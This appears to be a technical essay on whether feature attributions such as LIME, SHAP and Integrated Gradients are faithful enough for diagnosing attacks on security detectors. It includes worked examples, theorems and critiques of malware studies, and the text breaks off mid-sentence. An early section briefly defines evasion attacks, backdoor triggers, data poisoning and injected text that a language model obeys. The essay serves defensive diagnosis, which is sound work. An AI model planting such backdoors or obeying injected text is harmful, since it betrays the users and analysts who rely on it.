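# Testing whether feature attributions are faithful enough for attack diagnosis

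## What attack diagnosis asks of a feature attribution

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score that estimates how much it contributed to that output. A feature might be a word, a pixel, a byte count or a permission that an app requests. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, date from 2016 and 2017. Security teams use them because detectors of malware, intrusions and software flaws usually give no reason for their outputs, and someone then has to work out what happened. This work, called attack diagnosis, involves finding which input features, or which learned trigger, caused a model's output in a suspected attack. Attributions help with it only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on.

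VulDeePecker, a neural network from 2018 that looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, flagged a seven-line file excerpt. The last line contains a bug, a call to `memmove` that copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) ran two attribution methods on this alarm and got conflicting results. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to an earlier call, `wmemset`, which fills a different buffer and stays within its bounds. LIME gave high scores to `memmove` and marked `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability.

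An analyst with both lists has to decide which line to fix and whether to trust the detector next time. LIME's answer is right about the code, but the network could not have reached its verdict as a programmer would, by comparing the sizes 50 and 100. VulDeePecker cuts each excerpt to 50 tokens and replaces names and numbers with placeholders, so the network's input lacked most of the line that created the small buffer and did not show what numbers the remaining size tokens stood for. The network may still have relied on `memmove`, perhaps because the word is common in vulnerable training examples.

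### Two diagnostic jobs

Analysts use attributions for two jobs. In the more common one, the attack is on a network or a computer, and the model raised the alarm. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) write that the analyst of a flagged file needs to know why the model flagged it, whether the model relied on malicious behaviour or on an artefact of the dataset, and whether the same explanation would hold for similar files. Sometimes the system responds before any analyst has looked. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a design for controlling access to Amazon's cloud, includes an example in which the system automatically restricts a session with a risk score of 87.3. The audit record holds a SHAP score for every feature behind that decision, including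 a normal session length that lowered the risk a little.

The other job starts when the model itself has failed and someone suspects an attacker. There are several ways to make a model fail:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, for instance by padding malware with harmless code.
- A backdoor is a hidden rule, put into the model during training, that makes a chosen trigger pattern control the output.
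- Poisoned training data are examples that an attacker has added or altered to shift what the model learns. They are one way to plant a backdoor.
- Injected text is an instruction hidden in a web page or document, which a language model reads and then obeys as if its user had written it.

The right answer depends on whether the analyst is investigating an alarm or a model failure. The cause of an intrusion lies outside the model, in a process, a stolen password or a line of code, so an attribution is at most a lead to check against logs and disassembly. When the model has failed, the analyst needs to find what in the model and its input flipped the output, such as particular pixels or a sentence. Expert knowledge helps a good deal with investigating alarms but can mislead an analyst diagnosing a failed model. A backdoor trigger may be a meaningless patch of colour, so an analyst who discards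 every feature that makes no sense will miss it.

### Scores, baselines and signs

All the methods below explain a single number, the model score $s(x)$ for an input $x$. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it so that a higher value means stronger support for the output being explained, and holds the class fixed when computing the score for other inputs. The score can be a probability or a logit, the unbounded number that a classifier converts into a probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that LIME attributions fitted to logits describe changes in the logit, which is further from the model's final decision. A feature that raises a malware probability from 0.98 to 0.9999 looks negligible on the probability scale but raises the logit from about 3.9 to 9.2.

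An attribution is a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one number for each of the $d$ features. The numbers need a point of comparison, the baseline $x'$: a reference input, or a set of them, that stands for a feature being absent. Typical baselines are all zeros, the average of the data, or a sample of real inputs. Most methods aim for scores that add up to the difference between the explained input and the baseline, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the closest thing the field has to a universal target:

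$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = s(x) - s(x')$$

Zero is a natural baseline for some security features, such as the number of permissions an app requests, but an odd one for others, such as program size, which is never zero in a working program.

A positive score means that the feature pushed the model towards the output being explained, and a negative score means that it pushed the model away. Analysts rarely read the whole list of scores. They usually look at the top-k features, the k with the highest scores, where k is often ten. This can hide an evasion attack. If the attacker padded malware with harmless-looking code, that code has a negative score when the analyst explains the "malicious" score, so it doesn't appear in the top ten. If the analyst explains the "benign" score instead, the same code appears at the top of the list.

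### How the main methods compute their scores

A toy detector with two features and the score $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ 2x_1 + x_2)$ makes the methods easy to compare. The score rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1), so there is one unit of credit to divide between the features. Either feature alone is enough for a full alarm, since $f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 1$.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by rewriting the input as a row of switches $z$, where $z_i = 1$ keeps feature $i$ and $z_i = 0$ removes it (a deleted word, a greyed-out patch of an image). LIME turns off random subsets of switches, runs the model on each altered input $x_z$ and records the score. Each altered input gets a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where the width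 $\sigma$ sets how far "nearby" reaches. LIME then looks for the linear model $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(s(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

To keep the list readable, the method first picks a small number of features and fits weights $w_i$ only for those. These weights are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the quality of the fit gives an estimate of faithfulness, since a model that is highly nonlinear near the input may have no good linear approximation there.

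The toy detector has only four switch settings, with scores 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four are weighted equally, LIME gives each feature 0.5. With a narrow width ($D$ as the number of removed features, $\sigma = 1$), each gets about 0.06, because the fit depends mostly on inputs with at most one feature missing, and removing one feature doesn't change the score.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model score as the payoff:

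$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and the value function $v(S)$ gives the model's score when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in score that a feature makes over all orderings. In the toy detector, whichever feature comes first adds the full 1 to the score, and each comes first in half the orderings, so both get 0.5.

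Most models cannot run with features missing, so the value function has to supply values for them. Interventional SHAP chooses these values independently of the known features, for example by taking them from other files. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known features. When features depend on one another, the two rules can give different scores for the same model and file, so "the SHAP values" of a file are ambiguous unless the rule is specified.

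The sum also runs over a number of subsets that doubles with every added feature, and passes a million at 20. KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling. It fits a linear model to switched-off inputs as LIME does, but with the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features left on. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the fit over all subsets returns exactly the Shapley values. A fit over a sample returns an estimate, which can change from run to run. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP needs no sampling. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how it tracks what share of all subsets flows down each branch, which yields exact values in time proportional to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$.

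Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, or at least its gradients. The plain gradient $\partial s / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the score changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. It takes little compute, but it fails wherever the score has levelled off. At (1, 1), the toy detector's score is already at its maximum, so both gradients are zero, even though these two features are the only reason for the alarm.

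Integrated Gradients repairs this by adding up gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The formula, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The resulting attributions add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, apart from the approximation error. In the toy detector, both features increase together from 0 to 1, and the detector's score reaches its maximum a third of the way along. The gradients are 2 and 1 up to that point and zero afterwards, so the attribution is 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$.

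DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work backwards through a neural network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed LRP for image classifiers. LRP starts from the output score and redistributes it layer by layer, keeping the total the same in each. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text, giving every input variable a value for or against a class. DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), distributes the difference between the output and the output at a reference input, so a feature can get a nonzero score even where the gradient is zero. On the toy detector, DeepLIFT's simplest rule gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, 2/3 and 1/3. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both LRP and DeepLIFT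 can assign different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because their rules depend on the network's structure.

The methods give three different answers for a detector with two features and no randomness: an even split, a two-to-one split, and no credit to either feature. None of these answers contains an arithmetic mistake. They differ because the methods measure different properties of the model, which give different results when the function is flat or bent.

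### Four separate questions

Faithfulness concerns only how well an attribution reflects the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues refer instead to the model's behaviour on a particular input, which is easier to test because anyone who can query the model can observe it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

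*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false.

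Attack diagnosis depends most on explaining the model's wrong outputs. A faithful attribution of a false alarm shows what misled the detector, which is what someone diagnosing an evasion attack wants to know. If the only evidence for a method is that its top features match an expert's labels, the method has been shown to be plausible, but it may still explain wrong outputs badly.

Finally, an analyst needs to know whether the named feature caused the incident. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that rarely hold. Suppose a detector correctly flags a login at 3 a.m., and the attribution faithfully gives the hour the top score. The breach came from a stolen password, which no feature records, so blocking logins at 3 a.m. would not have stopped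 the thief from logging in at noon.

Three of these questions have answers in the VulDeePecker case. The model was right, LIME's explanation is the more plausible, and the `memmove` call causes the overflow. The question of faithfulness remains open. Warnecke and colleagues measured how far the detector's score fell when they removed each method's top features. Averaged over VulDeePecker's data, the two methods were almost level (0.574 for Integrated Gradients and 0.571 for LIME, where lower is better), but that average doesn't show which explanation is more faithful for this one excerpt.

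Agreement between attribution methods does not show that they are faithful either. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most influential features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk decisions in the cloud-access framework, and presents this as strong evidence that its explanations are consistent. They may be consistent, but two methods that remove features in similar ways can share the same error.

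### Detectors that learned a dataset quirk

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can be useless for finding an attack if the detector never learned what attacks look like. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained malware classifiers on Windows programs and examined what the classifiers had learned. Some of the programs were packed, meaning their contents were compressed or encrypted. Malware authors pack their files to hide them, but many legitimate developers also pack theirs. In the first experiment, every harmless file was unpacked and every malicious file was packed. The researchers extracted the important features with TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a small decision tree to imitate the classifier, and then inspected the bytes by hand.

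In four of five runs, the top feature was the string "QQSV", which appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and about 8% of the malicious ones. The four letters are machine code for a routine sequence of instructions that a common Microsoft compiler produces, and packing scrambles it. The classifier was more than 90% accurate, but it was distinguishing ordinary compiler output from scrambled bytes.

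Adding packed harmless files did not fix this. The classifier then relied on fragments of digital certificates, which tend to appear in harmless files but not in malware, even when every file in the dataset was packed. Across the experiments, Mohammed and Zhang judged 85–90% of the important features to be unrelated to malicious behaviour. They report the same pattern for a second type of model, XGBoost. However, the five importance values they list for XGBoost in the first experiment match those of the original classifier to the third decimal, which looks like a copying error, so the later experiments are the better evidence that the pattern comes from the data.

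A faithful attribution for one of these detectors has to point to compiler patterns and certificates. This result is correct, but it doesn't explain what the malware does. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem in 2016 in a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", a word from the message header that appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all in the atheism class. Warnecke and colleagues found quirks in all four security detectors they examined, such as the malicious PDF detector's use of the number of boxes in US letter size.

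For malicious Android apps, the attributions in the same study did lead to the attack, because the model had learned something about it rather than just quirks. The permission to send text messages received high scores, which fits a well-known malware family that makes money by secretly texting premium numbers.

A strange list of features may mean that the model relies on strange things, or that the attribution method misrepresented a sensible model. Sundararajan and colleagues found these possibilities hard to separate by experiment, so they turned to mathematical requirements. An analyst who wants to use "QQSV" as evidence against a detector needs an independent check that the detector uses it. Mohammed and Zhang's file counts provide a partial check by showing that the string separates the two classes well enough to be worth using.

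### What an error costs

An analyst who takes the certificate result as a fact about malware is likely to write a bad rule, such as one that blocks packed files without the leading certificate pattern. In one of Mohammed and Zhang's mixed datasets, about a third of the packed harmless files lacked that pattern, and the rule would block all of them. It would not stop a careful attacker for long, because the pattern sits in data appended after the program proper, and the attacker could probably add it without changing the malicious code.

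When a model has a backdoor, the danger is that the attribution misses the trigger. Shanklin and colleagues describe a developer who uses an explanation to find and remove a model's reliance on a misleading feature; if the explanation is unfaithful, the developer corrects the wrong feature. When the misleading feature is a planted trigger, the team filters the wrong pattern out of its training data, retrains the model and ends the investigation while the attacker's trigger still works.

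A team can also approve a model that it should have rejected. Mohseni and colleagues observe that people often take SHAP scores as proof that a detector has picked up real signs of malware. If the scores are plausible but unfaithful, the reviewer sees sensible features at the top of the list and approves a detector that depends on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about judges who consult predictions of reoffending, suggest that this combination may be the worst case. A bad lead in a single investigation wastes some hours, and the evidence on the machine will usually expose it. But a wrongly approved detector classifies every file that arrives afterwards, and nobody has a reason to re-examine it.

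## Theory: why sound attribution methods give different answers

The three attributions for the toy detector, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ 2x_1 + x_2)$, each describe a real property of it. These properties are easy to confuse because each is reported as a list of scores called feature importance.

### What each score measures

| Method | Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
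| Plain gradient | 0 and 0 | How fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly |
| Removing one feature at a time | 0 and 0 | The drop in the output when one feature goes and the other stays |
| LIME, narrow width | close to 0 and 0 | The slope of a linear fit that mostly ignores the input with both features missing |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 and 1/2 | The slope of a linear fit to all four on/off settings |
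| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | The average rise in the output as features switch on one at a time, in random order |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 and 1/3 | Each feature's share of the rise as both grow together from 0 to 1 |

The zeros are correct for small edits, because $2x_1 + x_2$ equals 3 at the explained input and the output doesn't change until that sum drops below 1. An attacker who deletes only one feature therefore doesn't change the output, while deleting both reduces it to 0. None of the lists shows this. The zeros suggest that neither feature matters, and the halves suggest that deleting one would halve the output.

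"Either one is enough" is a fact about the pair of features, so a list with one number per feature can't represent it. Suppose someone predicts the output by starting from a constant and adding a fixed score for each feature present. Whatever the scores, the predictions for (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sum as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The detector's real outputs sum to 1 for the first two inputs and 2 for the other two. The absolute values of the four prediction errors must therefore total at least 1, so at least one error is 0.25 or larger in size.

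LIME moves between the two kinds of answer as its width $\sigma$ changes. Let $w = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ be the weight of an input with one feature missing and $u = e^{-4/\sigma^2}$ the weight of the input with both missing. Solving the weighted fit gives each feature the score

$$\frac{(1+w)\,u}{w + 2u + wu}$$

With a very wide neighbourhood, both weights are 1 and the score is 1/2. The score is 0.36 at $\sigma = 2$ and about 0.000006 at $\sigma = 0.5$. An analyst who accepts a default width is therefore also choosing the score, probably without noticing.

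### Two routes from the baseline to the input

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide among the features the rise in the model's output from the baseline to the input, but they follow different paths between those two points. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, picture the possible inputs as a cube, or a square when there are two features. Shapley values average over the paths along the edges, where each feature changes from its baseline value to its input value in one step. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, where all the features change together.

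With a single baseline, Shapley values therefore depend only on the model's outputs at the corners, as *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) points out. The toy detector's factor of 2 doesn't affect them. If the detector were $\min(1,\ 100x_1 + x_2)$, its Shapley values would still be 1/2 and 1/2, but Integrated Gradients would give about 0.99 and 0.01.

The two methods meet if the jumps become small. Sundararajan and Najmi cut each feature into equal steps, treat every step as a player and compute Shapley values for the steps. As the steps shrink, the totals approach Integrated Gradients. On the toy detector, two half-steps per feature are enough to see it. If a half-step of $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output by the full 1. If a half-step of $x_2$ comes first, it adds 0.5, and two times out of three the next half-step belongs to $x_1$ and adds the other 0.5.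 The total for $x_1$ is $\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac12 = \frac23$. (With three steps it is 0.65, so the exact match at two steps is a coincidence.)

The choice of route depends on whether a feature's intermediate values are meaningful. A network connection could have half as many packets, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. On binary features like this, Integrated Gradients runs the model on inputs that no app could produce.

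The mathematical requirements behind the methods, called axioms, don't settle the matter either. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that each method is the only one that meets its own list of axioms. The two lists share four entries:

- Attributions for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- A feature that the model ignores gets zero.
- Features that play identical roles and have identical values get identical scores.
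- A feature's unit of measurement makes no difference.

The lists of conditions for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ in the last entry. For Shapley values, the condition is that if the output never falls when a feature rises, the feature's score must not fall either. For Integrated Gradients, it is proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, credit must be proportional to the features' values. Proportionality produces the toy detector's two-to-one split. If $x_1$ is measured in units half the size, its value is 2 instead of 1 and the detector becomes $\min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$. The output then depends only on the sum, so credit is divided in proportion to the values 2 and 1.

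Neither of these two requirements has anything to do with attacks, and it's hard to see why an analyst would prefer one. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss a model whose output is the smaller of two features, with values 5 and 1 and a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second feature, and they don't think either method's answer is clearly superior. (They print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, but their own formula gives 1/2 each.)

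### Local approximations over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as ways of fitting a linear model to the detector around the explained input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the linear model's error. The plain gradient corresponds to adding vanishingly small random noise to the input. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, uses larger noise. Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (removing one feature at a time) switch features off and weight the results differently. DeepLIFT doesn't fit this framework.

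From this they derive what they call a no free lunch theorem. If an attribution fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. For a linear detector that bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error. For the toy detector's four on/off settings, the bound is the 0.25 worked out above.

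The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of the methods. Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. So a method can score better on a fidelity test that alters inputs the same way the method does.

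Han and colleagues recommend methods that, given a linear model, return its weights. For continuous features, the plain gradient meets this test, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail because they return weight times value. But a method that fails can still be the better choice for explaining a particular score. Suppose a detector adds 0.001 to its score for every kilobyte, and a file is 500 kilobytes. The gradient is 0.001, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 0.5. Both are correct, but somebody asking why this file scored so high needs the 0.5. Han and colleagues' advice about feature types is more useful. They recommend methods that switch features off when the features are on/off, and they say none of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values.

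### Filling in missing features: interventional and conditional SHAP

In the toy detector, a missing feature is set to zero. When SHAP draws missing values from data instead, the attributions depend on whether it ignores the known features (interventional SHAP) or takes them into account (conditional SHAP).

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a very simple example. A model reads only $x_1$ and outputs it. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the attributions must sum to 1/2. Interventional SHAP assigns all of this to $x_1$, while conditional SHAP assigns 1/4 to each feature because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$.

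Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional answer is right because a program's inputs cause its output. Setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the missing features should be drawn from that distribution without conditioning on the known ones. The argument requires no assumptions about what causes what outside the computer. It is convincing for an analyst with a failed model, who needs to know which inputs the model uses.

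The drawback is that interventional SHAP has to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. With Windows programs, for example, it may combine one program's header with another program's byte counts. Mohseni and colleagues state in their Lemma 1 that whenever such feature groups are statistically dependent, the mixtures follow a different distribution from real files.

The feature groups appear to depend on each other in two public malware datasets, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, where Mohseni and colleagues found clear correlations between byte counts, strings and measures of randomness in the bytes. For a third dataset, EMBER-2024, they instead measured how much information pairs of groups give about the prediction jointly, beyond what each gives alone. This is weaker support for the lemma, because independent features can also score high on this measure. For example, two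 coin flips are independent, but you need to see both to know whether they match.

Lemma 1 also proves less than the paper's wording suggests. A faint correlation satisfies the lemma without making any mixture impossible, yet the paper describes the mixtures as ones that no real executable would exhibit. How much harm the mixtures do depends on how the detector behaves on them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a severe example, with two features that are always equal in the data and a class of step-shaped models that have the same average output. Adjusting one such model's outputs on impossible inputs can give it the same SHAP values as another model in the class, whatever the two models predict on real data. The SHAP values then carry no information about predictions on real data beyond the prediction being explained.

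Conditional SHAP avoids unreal mixtures, and Mohseni and colleagues prove three results about what happens instead. Lemma 2 concerns $m$ features that all encode the same hidden fact $Z$, such as whether a file is packed, so that any one of them reveals it completely. The model reads only the first, and its output is $g(R_1)$. The proof takes three steps:

1. With no features known, the value function is the average output, $\mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]$.
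2. With any one of the $m$ features known, $Z$ is known too, so the value function already equals the model's actual output. Further features add nothing.
3. In a random ordering, each feature comes first with probability $1/m$, and only the first one adds anything.

Each feature therefore gets

$$\phi_j = \frac{g(r_1) - \mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]}{m}$$

where $r_1$ is the first feature's value in the explained file. If a file scores 0.9, the average is 0.4 and five features are equivalent, each gets 0.1, including the four that the model never reads.

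Lemma 3 drops the requirement that one feature reveal the other completely. The model reads only $B$, and $R$ is merely correlated with it. The unused feature gets

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

Learning $R$'s value shifts the expected output if $R$ comes first in the ordering, but adds nothing if $R$ comes second, because $B$ has already determined the output. $R$'s score is the average of the two cases.

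The same formula shows that the sign of $\phi_R$ depends on the data (Lemma 4). Suppose a detector uses only byte randomness, its average output is 0.5, and $R$ records whether the file has a digital certificate. If the detector's output averages 0.8 on files with certificates in one dataset, the certificate's attribution is +0.15. If it averages 0.2 on such files in another dataset, the attribution is −0.15, even though the detector and the file being explained are the same.

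Listing the certificate may be useful to someone asking which signals in the data go along with high scores, but it misleads someone asking which features the model uses. Conditional SHAP is also less reliable when values rarely repeat. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value in a file is unique in the dataset, and SHAP uses that dataset directly, all features get equal scores whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but they found no principled way to decide how close the values must be.

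### The duplicate-feature experiment

Mohseni and colleagues tested Lemma 2 on EMBER-2018 with two detectors built from many decision trees, LightGBM and XGBoost. They added exact copies of existing features and measured how much SHAP credit the originals lost. When they added one copy of each of 20 features, the total credit of the originals in LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% that the lemma predicts.

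They then increased the number of copies step by step to 100. With LightGBM, the originals lost 44.6% of their credit on average, and the loss levelled off between 40% and 50%. With XGBoost, the mean loss was 37.9% and the median only 28.9%. Some feature groups lost more than 80%, and in a few cases the originals gained credit.

The match at 0.495 may not show what it seems to. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed and never say whether they retrained them after adding the copies, but their explanation of the results implies that they did. They put XGBoost's erratic losses down to "greedy split selection and tie-breaking among exact duplicates", and a tree selects its splits only during training. A tree trained before the copies existed couldn't use them.

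The totals also hint that the model itself changed. The copies received 2.262, so originals and copies together had 4.323, about 6% more than the 4.08 the originals had without the copies. If credit had only moved between twins in an unchanged model, the total should have stayed at 4.08, with 2.04 on each side. Estimation error could also explain the increase.

If the detectors were retrained, the new trees use some of the copies, so SHAP correctly assigns them credit. Part of the "lost" credit then reflects a real change in the model. Accuracy can stay the same despite this change, because a copy is exactly as useful for prediction as its original.

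The levelling off is also hard to reconcile with Lemma 2, which predicts that ten copies of a feature will take 91% of the original's credit. Mohseni and colleagues attribute the levelling off to further copies entering few or no splits, but under the lemma a copy takes its share whether or not the model uses it. The measured scores seem to have depended on which features the trees split on, whereas conditional SHAP can also credit features the trees don't use. The paper doesn't name the SHAP software or settings it used.

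The lemma is proved, so it holds regardless. A clean test of it would require freezing a trained detector, adding columns that the detector ignores, and computing both interventional and conditional SHAP. The ignored columns' interventional scores should be zero, and their conditional scores should follow $1/m$.

One partial remedy is to score related features as a group. If the $m$ equivalent features in Lemma 2 are treated as a single player, that player gets the whole difference, however large $m$ is. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a more general case for grouping. It proves that giving each feature its own score fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for group scores.

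### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of attribution methods, a positive score does not guarantee that lowering the feature would lower the alarm. Analysts often use attributions to make this kind of prediction.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

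The first assumption is that the question concerns changes of at most some size $\delta$, and that part of the baseline lies outside that range. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size usually satisfy the second assumption.

Now someone has to decide between two claims about the model, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls", using only the attribution. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first claim, in the worst case over all models for which it is true, and let sensitivity be the same for correctly switching to the second. The theorem says that

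$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule for reading the scores can promise to beat it.

Two one-feature detectors show why. Both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 0.5 at the explained input $x = 1$. The first detector's output rises steadily between these points, while the second's climbs to 0.7 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls. Completeness requires the feature to score +0.5 in both, yet lowering $x$ slightly from 1 reduces the first detector's output and raises the second's. The proof generalises this by constructing a model for any combination of score and behaviour near the input.

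The theorem leaves open that attributions work well on most real models, since training might favour models for which they do. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this in 2022 with small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them from security. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

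SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the theorem's two requirements but lack a guarantee about nearby inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe a different result when they summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

Many malware detectors use decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so the 2022 theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Günther and colleagues cover trees. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. This is a very weak requirement, but interventional SHAP doesn't meet it for trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values of a file depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the file, so a deep enough tree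 can give any finite set of other files any predictions and still produce the same SHAP values. Explaining more files doesn't help, as long as their number is finite.

SHAP does become informative for trees with a known maximum depth, but this helps little in practice. A LightGBM or XGBoost detector adds up many trees, and the sum is equivalent to one extremely deep tree. That depth is limited, so SHAP does rule something out, but the theorem doesn't establish how much. Günther and colleagues still consider attributions reasonable for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little damage.

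### Why direct tests escape the theorem

The impossibility result restricts what someone can infer from the attribution alone. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues work out what this costs for the question of whether the model is sensitive to a feature. They assume that the output never changes faster than some rate $L$, try $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$, and declare the model sensitive if any of them moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This procedure never raises a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with probability at least

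$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, five runs give a 92% probability of detecting a 1% output change from a 5% change in one feature. For ten features changed together, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few named features but infeasible for a blind search through thousands. An attribution can help by suggesting which few to test.

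The formula doesn't cover tree-based detectors, because their output jumps and a jump has no maximum rate of change. Random trials can miss a narrow band of inputs where the output differs. But analysts often have a specific edit in mind, such as removing two particular strings, and they can check whether that edit stops the alarm by running the detector once on the edited file.

### How large the error is

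We know the toy detector's formula, so we can easily compute each attribution's error. Suppose we predict the output after a removal by subtracting the removed features' scores from 1. If $x_1$ is removed, the real output is still 1. The zeros give a prediction of 1, the Shapley values give 0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives 0.33. If both features are removed, the real output is 0. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 0, but the zeros still give 1.

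Nobody can do this on paper for a real detector. The gap between the conditional and interventional value functions, for example, is

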